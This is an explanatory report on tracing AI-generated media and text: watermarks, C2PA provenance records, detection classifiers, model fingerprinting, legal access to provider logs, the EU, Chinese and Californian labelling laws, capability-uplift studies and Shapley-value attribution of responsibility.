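A picture contains far more data than a paragraph, so there is more room to hide a watermark. Some software adds the watermark to a finished image by changing many pixels very slightly. Other methods add it during generation, for example by placing a pattern in the random noise from which an image generator starts. The watermark often carries between 30 and 100 bits, which is enough for an identification number.

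Whether a mark can still be detected depends heavily on the marking method and on what happens to the picture. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares nine ways of marking a finished image, with detectors set to raise a false alarm on only one unmarked image in a thousand. The detectors still found 46% to 99% of the marks after an edit to part of the picture, and 15% to 93% after an edit to the whole picture. When a model turned the marked picture into a video, the best method kept only 40% of its marks. The paper also cites an audit of one type of image generator in which a single marked picture could be enough for someone to forge the mark, and a forged mark could make an innocent company look like the source.

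Companies have adopted marks for pictures and sound much faster than for text. In May 2025, more than 10 billion items carried a SynthID mark, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*. A year later, according to PPC Land, the count was over 100 billion images and videos plus 60,000 years of audio, and people had used the checking feature in the Gemini app 50 million times. OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao now use SynthID, and anyone can check files from all of them with a detector at Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. OpenAI also has its own public tool for checking images and, since July, supported audio files.

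These totals count what companies have marked, not how much of the generated content in circulation carries a mark. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) tested 200 pictures made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and shared on X. OpenAI's checking tool found SynthID in 36 of them (18%) and in none of the comparison images made without AI. The earliest marked picture dated from 25 April 2026, while OpenAI was still introducing the mark, so most of the other 164 probably never had one. A sample from this month would presumably have a higher share of marked pictures, but the older ones will stay unmarked.

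A mark in a sound file would not necessarily have helped Deborah Del Mastro, who heard the clone of her daughter's voice over the phone. Unless somebody records such a call, the victim has no file to check.

### Signed records attached to a file

Provenance metadata accompanies a file much as paperwork accompanies a bank transfer. Most of it follows a standard called C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group that includes camera makers, software companies and news organisations. The record is called a manifest, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a set of signed assertions about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI.

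When an image generator produces a picture, the software records assertions about it, such as the name of the tool. It also calculates a hash, a short number that changes if the picture does. It then signs both with a private key and attaches the signed record to the file, with a certificate that identifies the signer. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If somebody has altered a protected part of the picture or the record, the hash or the signature will no longer match.

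This check involves no threshold or estimate, so an intact record is much stronger evidence than a watermark score. The record can also hold details that would not fit in a watermark, such as a list of edits. A coalition programme certifies the products that write and read these records and the bodies that issue certificates, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026).

The signature protects less than many people assume. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), C2PA's only security claims are that software can detect tampering with the record and changes to certain parts of the file. The check ignores other parts, which fall within an "exclusion range". The standard also does not establish that a picture is authentic. A photograph of a staged scene can carry a genuine signature, and a record can leave out an edit that nobody entered.

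The larger weakness is that the record is easily lost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that screenshots, conversion to another format and most uploads remove it, and OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) adds resizing. A picture can therefore leave ChatGPT with a complete record and reach viewers without one, even if nobody meant to hide anything. Text copied out of a chat window never has a record, because there is no file to attach it to.

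OpenAI puts both C2PA records and SynthID marks on its images. The record holds the detail, and the mark may remain after the record is lost. If OpenAI's checking tool finds neither, the tool reports no conclusion about where the image came from.

A missing record would be more informative if nearly every legitimate file had one. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that to deter people from removing the metadata, a platform would have to treat its absence as grounds for suspicion. That would be fair only if photographers and ordinary users attached records to real pictures too, and websites preserved them. Some of the tools already exist. Leica sold the first consumer camera with C2PA in October 2023, Adobe builds the records into its editing programs, and Anthropic attaches them to supported image files that Claude creates. But participation is voluntary for most of the people and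 websites that handle a picture, and a news agency that rejected every photograph without a record would have to discard many genuine ones.

### Guessing from the content alone

Classifiers appeal to teachers and editors because they need no cooperation from anyone. Developers typically train them on large numbers of human-written and AI-generated texts to tell the two apart. Pangram, a commercial detector, splits a document into segments, estimates the probability that each is AI-generated, and combines these estimates into a label for the whole document. Such tools can help an investigator decide whether to trace a text, but they usually don't identify the model that generated it.

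Error rates that sound low can still produce many false accusations if most of the texts are human. Take one million texts, of which 2%, or 20,000, are generated. A detector with 95% sensitivity catches 19,000 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 980,000 human texts, that adds 9,800 false alarms. It flags 28,800 texts in all, and people wrote about a third of them. In general, if π is the share of generated texts, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

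πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The same arithmetic applies to watermarks. Suppose that 2% of a million 200-token passages carry OpenAI's text watermark, and that the detector catches 80% of these with a false-positive rate of 1%. About 38% of its flags would be wrong. If users had changed a quarter of the words in every marked passage, 74% would be wrong. A company can choose a stricter threshold, but the detector will then miss more marked text. According to Nemecek and colleagues, OpenAI raised this concern in 2024, when it explained why it had built a text watermark and decided not to release it.

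The formula also shows why the false-positive rate matters so much. The best classifiers have improved greatly on this measure since 2023, when OpenAI withdrew its own classifier for low accuracy. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period that should contain almost no generated text, and it flagged two. At that rate, the million texts above would produce about 100 false alarms instead of 9,800, and around 99.5% of the flags would be correct. An open detector in the same study flagged 1,593 control pages, and Pangram found no sign of AI writing in any of them. How much weight a flag deserves therefore depends heavily on which detector produced it.

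The test in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) is less reassuring because it was too small to rule out the false-positive rate that caused trouble in the example. Pangram and its competitor GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 generated ones, but a detector with a true false-positive rate of 1.5% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of classifying all 200 human texts correctly.

The two tools also disagree more often than those scores suggest. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero labelled 108 of 500 newspaper articles human after an earlier version of Pangram had labelled all 500 AI-generated. Nobody knows which tool was right. Much of the disagreement may come from how each tool classifies texts that a person and a model wrote together. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found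 very few false positives when it counted only GPTZero's "AI" label. When it also counted "mixed" labels and accepted low-confidence results, false positives became about ten times as common. A university that wants to catch every use of AI will therefore accuse many more innocent applicants than one that looks only for essays written entirely by a model.

Detection rates also vary with language. In the web study, Pangram 4 caught 71% of the generated non-English texts and the open detector caught 36%. Nemecek and colleagues cite evidence that classifiers flag non-native writers of English more often than others, apparently because a limited vocabulary makes their sentences more predictable. A watermark detector does not have this bias because it checks for traces of a key rather than analyzing style.

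Classifiers for images and video seem to perform worse. Jia and colleagues report that FatFormer, an image detector, scored 98.2% on one standard test set and 76.7% on another. A detector called SAFE reached 88.4% on images from unfamiliar generators but only 58.6% on unfamiliar subject matter. Many older detectors recognised fewer than half of the fakes after the images were recaptured with another device, and one recognised almost none. On a difficult set of generated videos, general-purpose vision models without special training caught between 22% and 23%. A newsroom that receives a clip after several rounds of copying faces roughly these conditions, so it should not put much weight on a detector's failure to flag the clip.

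### Matching a text to a family of models

Models' writing styles differ enough that statistical methods can often be used to identify which model wrote a text. For example, one model may use many headings and lists, and another may repeat certain words. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) defines a fingerprint of this kind as a regularity that developers did not intend and that a checker can use without altering the model or holding a key.

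The checker collects many answers from each suspected model and measures features such as sentence length, punctuation, grammar and word choice. A classifier learns which combinations of features belong to which model, then assigns the text of unknown origin to the closest match. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama. Guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. The classifier was right 81% of the time on unaltered answers and 72% after another model had paraphrased them in full. When the researchers also removed the opening and closing words, formatting, capital letters and punctuation, accuracy fell to 56%.

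The fingerprint survives rewriting much better than the text watermarks in the tests above. Most of the identifying information was in word choice, which on its own was a better guide to the source model than layout or grammar. Accuracy is even higher on popular chatbots. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a classifier told five chat systems apart 97.1% of the time, and 88.9% of the time when the words were in random order.

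These figures overstate how well the method would work in an investigation, because each experiment supplied a short list that included the right answer. If a ninth model had written the text, the classifier of Modarres and colleagues would still have named one of the eight. An investigator with an anonymous letter doesn't have such a list. Instructions to write in a certain style also affect the match, because they change the habits that the method measures. An accuracy of 81% might help the police decide which company to approach first, but it would be weak evidence against that company in court, since even with the right model on the list the method is wrong about one time in five.

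Fingerprinting works better when the investigator can query the model directly. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* also describes LLMmap, a method that sends eight carefully chosen prompts to a service and identifies which of 42 model versions is answering, with more than 95% accuracy. A regulator could use a similar method to check whether a company's chatbot runs on the model the company claims. The method can't trace a paragraph found in an email, because it relies on the model's answers to those prompts.

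### Models that anyone can run

The software that picks each token adds text watermarks such as the green list and SynthID-Text, and this software is separate from the model's weights. A company that hosts its own model controls both, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose software that adds no mark. Nemecek and colleagues relied on this in their experiment, generating answers from Gemma and Llama with the mark on and then off. They could not have done this with Claude because Anthropic gives users no way to turn a mark on or off.

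Even a hosted model's output can lose the mark when a customer changes how the model picks tokens. Anthropic warns that six of its older Claude models may not apply the mark reliably if the customer changes the defaults for certain sampling settings, such as the one that controls randomness. Anyone running an open-weight model controls all of these settings.

Image generators raise the same difficulty. Jia and colleagues note that people can run a model without its marking component, so the absence of a mark proves nothing about images made outside the participating services. People can also leave out provenance metadata, because the surrounding program attaches it to the file after the model has finished. A developer can ship an open-weight model with marking software and ask people to use it, and many honest users probably will, but those who want to deceive somebody have a reason not to.

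Classifiers and fingerprints still work on open-weight models because they don't depend on the developer. Fingerprinting is easier in one respect, because an investigator can download the model and generate as many samples as the comparison needs. But open weights also let downstream modifiers create thousands of related models, which are hard to tell apart. When Modarres and colleagues compared Llama models in pairs, they picked the right one between 61% and 72% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Results varied widely for distilled models, which learn from a stronger "teacher" model: one could be distinguished from its teacher 75% of the time and another almost always. Proving that one model learned from another is also a different task from telling them apart.

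A correct match to an open-weight model is also less useful to an investigator. If a fraudulent letter came from Claude, the police can approach Anthropic, which may have a record of the exchange, whereas a match to Llama may give them only the model's name.

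## Tracing generated content to a person, and what labelling laws require

Suppose somebody had recorded the call to Deborah Del Mastro, and a mark in the audio identified the service that cloned her daughter's voice. The police could then ask the company that runs the service who generated the audio, but they would find out only if the company had kept records of this and the law let the police obtain them.

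### From a service to an account holder

The company has to find when its model generated the clip. If the mark contains a unique number that the company stored with the customer's account, an employee can look it up. Otherwise the company must search its prompt logs, which record what users typed and what the model returned. A clip that has passed through a phone line no longer matches the original file, but the spoken words may still match a script in the log, and searching for an exact sentence is easy.

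The log entry leads to an account. Many services ask a new user for little more than an email address or a phone number, but they often also record when the user connected and from which internet addresses. Payment details can be the best lead, because the bank that issued the card had to verify its holder. An AI company that never asks for identification can still use these details to help the police identify a user, but only if the user is a paying customer.

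In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets out what investigators need to obtain each kind of record. They can get a subscriber's name, address, connection times, network addresses and card or bank account number with a subpoena, which doesn't require a judge's approval in advance. To get the content of messages, they generally need a search warrant, which means convincing a judge that the records probably contain evidence of a crime. They can order the company to preserve its existing records for 90 days while they apply, and can renew that order. Congress wrote the Act for email and remote storage, so lawyers can dispute how well it fits chatbot conversations.

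A victim who wants compensation can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to subpoena the company. Many American courts first require the plaintiff to try to notify the anonymous user and to produce some evidence for the claim.

In a case unsealed in Maine in October 2025, investigators tried to identify a ChatGPT user from his prompts. A man suspected of running child abuse websites told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and shared some harmless prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. The agents obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to hand over what it held on whoever had typed them. They had already identified a suspect from remarks he had made about his life, so OpenAI's records could at most confirm his identity.

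### Where the trail breaks

A log identifies an account, which several people may use. Families share subscriptions, and offices sometimes give a whole department one login. Criminals also use other people's accounts. In 2023 the security company Group-IB found ChatGPT logins from more than 100,000 infected devices in data that criminals were trading. If one of the buyers had used such an account for fraud, the log would have pointed to the account's owner.

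Resellers also make tracing harder. Many apps pass their customers' requests to another company's model through a single business account. The company running the model can tell which app sent a prompt, but only the app's operator knows which customer typed it. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had stolen customers' access keys to its hosted OpenAI service and resold the access to people who made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. The keys belonged to innocent businesses, and Microsoft had to sue the group as unnamed defendants. Two months later it named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

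Companies also delete logs, often to protect their users. In 2025 OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days after the user deleted it, and under some business agreements it kept no content at all. European data protection law also requires companies to keep personal data only for as long as they need it. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. OpenAI objected that this harmed its users' privacy, and the duty to keep new chats ended that September. Such an order can't recover what a company has already erased. Del Mastro testified in the Senate about two months after the call, and by then a service with a 30-day limit might have had no logs left.

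Someone who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't need an account and leaves no logs with a company. Their computer may contain evidence, but the police need a suspect before they can search it.

Even a complete log may identify someone other than the person who used the content. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the state's primary. The audio-security company Pindrop concluded that the clip came from the voice service ElevenLabs. Paul Carpenter, a magician, had used the service to make it. He said that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid him 150 dollars for the clip and that he hadn't known how Kramer would use it. Kramer admitted arranging the calls. The federal communications regulator fined him 6 million dollars, though a jury later acquitted him of criminal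 charges. ElevenLabs' records could have identified Carpenter, but investigators needed phone records and witnesses to connect the calls to Kramer.

### What each law requires a mark to contain

The EU, China and California now require AI companies to mark generated content, but none requires the mark to name the user.

| | EU: AI Act, Article 50 | China: labelling measures | California: AI Transparency Act |
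|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Text, images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Images, audio, video |
| Names the provider | Not required | Yes, by name or code | Yes |
| Names the system | Not required | No | Yes, with its version |
| Identifies the file | Not required | Yes, by number | Yes, by number, date and time |
| Names the user | No | No | No |
| Who must apply it | Providers add a machine-readable mark; deployers label deepfakes and some published text | Providers add hidden and often visible labels; platforms check and add their own; users declare what they publish | Providers |
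| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Left to other laws | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |
| In force in December 2026 | All of these duties; older systems have had to carry machine-readable marks since 2 December | All of these duties, since 1 September 2025 | Providers' duties, as amended on 30 September; platforms follow on 1 January 2027 |

The EU requires the least information. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider must make its output detectable as AI-generated or manipulated, but need not record where the content came from or who changed it. The guidelines exempt source code, very short outputs such as single words, and messages that only machines read. As Paul, Weiss point out, the duty applies to systems rather than models, so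 it also covers a company that builds a product on somebody else's model. That company may use the mark its supplier adds, but is still responsible if the mark is inadequate.

The voluntary code of practice is more specific than the Act. Signatories must use at least two kinds of machine-readable mark where necessary, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). They must also sign and time-stamp their metadata, the law firm Freshfields reports. The signature's certificate will often reveal the provider, which the Act doesn't require. Ordinary text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only in passages of more than 200 tokens. In prose of about that length, the detector that Nemecek and colleagues tested missed most of the watermarks.

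Article 50 has separate rules for generating content and publishing it. A deployer must visibly label deepfakes, and must also label generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless an editor has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. According to the European Commission, a deployer must have authority over how the system is used, but doesn't need technical control of it. A client who orders an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether to use AI is therefore not a deployer. Someone in Kramer's position, who commissioned a cloned voice for a political campaign, probably would be. Platforms that only distribute other people's fakes are not deployers, and neither are private individuals who make fakes for purely personal purposes. Article 50 does not require anyone to identify the person responsible, even in these last two cases,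 where a victim would most want to know.

Enforcement has only just become possible for many products, because systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company, and those built into the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most of the rest (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). Many countries were slow to prepare. Only eight member states had a notified contact point by March, seven months after the deadline, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao Ya (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

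China requires more information and gives duties to more people. The *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, require providers to put a hidden label in each file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Where the content could mislead the public, providers must also add a label that people can see or hear. A mandatory technical standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, requires lettering on a picture to be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side, and lets an audio clip carry either a spoken notice or the Morse code for "AI". The hidden label also records whether the content is confirmed, possible or suspected AI-generated material, because platforms must add labels to suspicious uploads that arrive without one.

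Yu Yonghe, a senior official at China's internet regulator, argued in February that the labels show who generated content and where it came from. His article, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, reports that the main AI services had labelled more than 150 billion items in four months. But the standard's metadata fields identify the service rather than its customer. They also record only the latest platform to distribute the file, which Yu says saves costs. An investigator can therefore identify the first and last companies to handle a file, but not those in between.

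Chinese authorities can probably still identify many users under other rules. An earlier regulation on synthetic media, the Deep Synthesis Provisions, requires providers to keep logs, according to Conventus Law, and also covers identity verification, according to a compliance guide by Tech Jacks Solutions. An official with a file's reference number can thus ask the provider which verified customer it belongs to. Under the labelling measures, a provider may give a user a clip without the visible label, but it must explain the user's own duty to label the content and must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter or forge a label, or to supply tools for doing so. Article 50 has no such ban, and the Californian act has none for ordinary users.

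California requires the most detailed mark and gives the strongest protection to the user's identity. The legislature rewrote the act this autumn through SB 1000, which took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the bill removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the duties now apply to small providers too. The bill also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label. The hidden disclosure must give the provider, the system and its version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content.

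Each provider must also offer a free tool that reads these disclosures. According to the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), the tool must not display personal information from a file unless the person concerned has expressly agreed, after a warning that the information cannot be retracted from copies already in circulation. Providers also must not require personal information for access to their AI systems beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the act. Read literally, this would stop a voice-cloning company from requiring customers to identify themselves before using its service, whereas banks must identify their customers. Courts may well read it more narrowly, since a literal reading could also stop providers from requiring payment card details.

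Only government lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can sue under the act. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that victims cannot sue under it. If a court counted one violation a day, a provider that ignored the act for a year would owe about 1.8 million dollars, a serious sum for a small company but trivial for OpenAI or Google.

From January, large platforms must look for provenance data, show users what it contains, and not knowingly remove it. Under a companion law, AB 2713 (CalMatters, 2026), they need not keep or display personal information. Also from January, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly offer systems that lack the hidden disclosure, according to Morgan Lewis, although someone running a model at home can still switch the disclosure off.

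### Should a mark identify the user?

A legislator could go further and require every output to carry a number identifying the customer who generated it. This is technically easy for pictures and sound. An image watermark can often hold 33 bits, which is enough to give everyone on earth a different number.

The main argument for doing so is deterrence. A teenager who wants to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, or an employee who wants to imitate a manager's voice, will probably use a convenient online service and take few precautions. Some would decide against it if they knew the file could be traced to them. Police could also handle more cases, because they could read the number from the file without needing a company to search its logs. The effect on professional fraudsters would be smaller, because they have more reason to use stolen accounts or open-weight models.

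South Korea tested a related idea on internet comments. From 2007, large websites had to verify the identity of people who posted. By the communications regulator's count, the share of malicious comments fell only from 13.9% to 13.0%. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of the web portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The Constitutional Court struck the law down a year later, noting that illegal posts hadn't fallen significantly and that users had moved to foreign websites. Insulting a stranger is much less serious than faking a kidnapping, so the result doesn't transfer directly to fraud. But it is a reason to doubt that identifying everyone changes behaviour much, particularly when people can easily go elsewhere.

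With text, searching across many users also produces false matches. Suppose a provider gives each of 100 million users a separate key for the "green list" watermark. To find out who generated an anonymous letter, it has to test the letter against every key. The 200-token passage in the earlier example had about a one-in-90,000 chance of matching a single key by accident. With 100 million keys, about 1,100 innocent users would match it.

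Testing N keys with a false-positive rate of f produces about N × f false matches. To expect only one false match in a hundred searches, f must be one in ten billion, or a z-score of about 6.4. With the same share of green tokens, the letter would need to be about 450 tokens long and largely unedited. Schemes that encode a user number bit by bit avoid the search, but each extra bit also requires more text.

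A correct match can still implicate the wrong person. The number identifies an account, whose login may have been shared or stolen. Someone could also forge the number. The forgery that Jia and colleagues describe needs only one marked picture, so a forger could put the number from a person's harmless picture on an illegal one. Even when the mark works as intended, it identifies the person who generated the content, as Carpenter did, rather than the person who commissioned it, as Kramer did. Juries may give a number hidden in a file more weight than it deserves because it looks like a fingerprint.

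The loss of privacy mostly affects people who have done nothing wrong. If the same number appears in everything a person generates, anybody who can read it can connect that person's posts on a health forum with their job applications, even without knowing their name. Once one of those texts is linked to a name, the others can be too. A provider could encrypt the number so that nobody else can read it, but the provider would then hold a key that could identify the users behind anonymous writing, which governments and hackers would both want.

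Some countries also legally protect anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that required authors to put their names on campaign leaflets, in part because anonymity protects unpopular speakers from retaliation. A hidden number reveals less than a printed name, so a court might accept a law requiring one in voice clones but reject a law requiring one in all text. But a worker who uses a chatbot to translate a complaint about an employer has much the same reason as a pamphleteer to fear exposure.

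Colour printers show how such a mark can be used beyond its original purpose. Many print a pattern of tiny yellow dots on every page, originally to help trace counterfeit money. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded one manufacturer's pattern and found that it contained the date, the time and the printer's serial number. In 2017 similar dots appeared on a secret American intelligence report published by the news site The Intercept. The FBI found the source, Reality Winner, mainly by checking which employees had printed the report, but anyone with a scan could have read the dots.

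The case for putting a user number in every output is therefore weak, especially for text. A random number for each file allows most of the same tracing with less loss of privacy. The public learns nothing about the user from it and can't connect two files by the same person, but a court can order the provider to reveal which account generated a particular clip. China and California already require the number. California doesn't require providers to keep a record connecting it to an account, so an investigator there may find an intact identifier that can't be traced to anyone. A legislator who wanted more tracing could require providers to keep that record for a limited period, perhaps six months and perhaps only for realistic voices and faces, without making them store whole conversations.

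## Measuring a capability and deciding who supplied it

A number hidden in a file is useful only once the file exists. Officials who worry that a model could help criminals break into a hospital's computers want to know what the model can do before anyone tries. They also want to know which company supplied the ability, when several may have worked on the model and the software around it.

Supplying a capability differs from sending money. Someone who sends 12,000 dollars through a bank has 12,000 dollars less, but a developer that puts a model's weights online keeps everything it had. The people who download the weights get a large file of numbers, and how much they can do with it depends on what they add to it. If somebody publishes better planning software three months later, everyone with a copy of the weights can do more without receiving a new model.

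### Why a test gives a lower bound

Capability elicitation means getting a model to perform a task as well as it can. Testers can improve the prompt, train the model further, give it tools, or let it compute longer before it answers. If they succeed, they know the ability exists, but failure doesn't rule it out, because somebody with more time or skill might do better.

The effect of extra computing time is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a model finds a certain software flaw in 2% of its attempts. A tester who runs it once will probably record a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, an attacker who makes n attempts succeeds at least once with probability

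1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 87%. Repetition helps only when the attacker can recognise a success, but this is often easy with software flaws because the program crashes or reveals secret data.

Further training can add as much. Developers track pre-training by its "loss", which measures how badly the model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer explains that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and software rewards its successes. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. An official who tested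 the earliest of these models would have learned little about what Anthropic could get from a pre-trained model with a similar loss eight months later.

The choice of set-up also makes it hard to compare companies. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the surrounding software and the computing power used when the model runs. On Anthropic's index, its Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. But Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Some of the three-point gap may therefore come from the difference in set-up.

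A score can also be too high, for example if the model saw the answers during training. Even when it isn't inflated, a score is a lower bound only for the tested task. A model that answers exam questions about laboratory work may be little help to someone doing that work.

### What a model adds to a person's ability

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with the other tools they already have. It is a difference between groups rather than a property of the model. In the basic study design described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to a model and some without, and researchers compare how often each group succeeds.

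The largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory found no clear uplift. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet and language models (77 people) or the internet alone (76). The models ran without their usual safety classifiers. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used a model.

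Only four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five (6.6%) without. So few finished that the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Other results suggested a smaller benefit. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval again included no effect. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

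Work on a computer gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems from eight collections, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the collections had scores from experts who had used the internet, and novices with models beat those scores on three. The sample was small: ten people without science backgrounds, who alternated between the two conditions on a fixed schedule, and 47 with science and programming experience, who typically did one task each. Participants also knew whether they had a model, which can affect effort.

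The two results are compatible because the models were good at supplying answers, but the novices in the laboratory also had to choose the right materials, keep cells alive for days and notice when something had gone wrong. Both groups also had trouble getting the best answers out of the models. Hong and colleagues found that participants struggled to get accurate answers on the harder design work, and in the computer study the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. A skilled user might therefore have got more uplift from the same models. Both trials used models from 2025, and current ones are much stronger, so the weak laboratory result is no reason for confidence about a model released this autumn.

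Uplift also depends on which tools the comparison group may use. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 20% with the models already on the market, and 22% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 17 percentage points over the internet but only two over its competitors. Its developer can truthfully say that the release changes little, but each competitor could say the same about its own model if the others had already been available when it was released.

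### Three parties and 300% of the result

The same difficulty arises when several companies work on one product. Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to find a flaw in a hospital's software and break in. One company developed the model, another retrained it on examples of insecure code, and a third wrote the software that lets it run programs and check the results. The agent would have found nothing if any of the three contributions had been missing.

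A natural way to measure a contribution is to remove it and see how much of the result disappears, but contributions measured this way can add up to more than 100%. If a break-in depended on the developer, the modifier and the toolmaker, removing any one of them would have prevented it, so each contributed 100% and the total is 300%.

If the criminal had instead run two finished models and both had found the flaw, the method would fail in the opposite direction. Removing either model would leave the other to find the flaw, so each one's measured contribution would be zero, although together they account for the whole break-in. Courts face both problems in their own tests of causation.

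Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, published a way to make the shares add up in 1953. Line up the parties in every possible order, credit each with what it adds when it joins those already there, and take the average. For n parties, where v(S) is what a group S can achieve, party i receives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i.

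When all three companies are necessary, the one that comes last completes the agent and gets full credit for that order. Each comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit. When either of two models is enough, the one that comes first gets the credit, so each gets half.

The method also works when contributions are unequal. Suppose the developer's model finds 40 flaws alone, 60 after retraining, 70 with the toolmaker's software, and 100 with both. The other two companies find nothing without the model.

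| | Flaws lost if this party is removed | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 100 | 68.3 |
| Modifier | 30 | 13.3 |
| Toolmaker | 40 | 18.3 |
| Total | 170 | 100 (after rounding) |

These shares are a poor guide to who should pay because they don't reflect what anyone knew, what precautions each company took or who profited. The shares would be the same even if the toolmaker had ignored ten reports of misuse and the developer had spent a year on safety tests.

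The shares also depend on which parties are counted. In the example where all three companies are necessary, suppose two firms had replaced the toolmaker, each writing half of its software. There would then be four necessary parties, and the developer's share would fall from a third to a quarter, although the developer had done nothing differently. Adding the criminal would lower it to a fifth.

Substitutes distort the result even more. If a rival's model would have worked just as well with the same retraining and software, adding the rival to the original three cuts the developer's share from a third to a twelfth. The rival, whose model the criminal never used, also gets a twelfth, and the modifier and the toolmaker get five twelfths each. A hospital seeking compensation would find it strange that what each party owed depended on an unused product, though economists may have good reasons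 to value a replaceable input less.

Legislators usually avoid this arithmetic by choosing a rule that officials can apply. For example, under the European Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Such a rule still has to be justified by what the parties could have done to prevent harm, and the Shapley value can't provide that justification.

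### Tracing an ability back to the training data

The contributors also include the people who wrote the material the model learned from. If a model explains an unusual attack, someone may want to know which documents it learned this from. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) describe this problem as "still largely unsolved" in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*.

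The most direct test would be to remove a document, retrain the model and compare the answers, but retraining for every document would be far too expensive, so researchers use approximations. Influence functions estimate how an answer would shift if one training example had counted slightly more or less. Other methods search for similar text, or adapt the Shapley value to treat documents as the contributors. Text matching can work for a distinctive fact, but Wührl and colleagues note that it doesn't work for a writing style. Facts that appear in thousands of documents raise the same problem as the two sufficient models, because removing any one document changes almost nothing.

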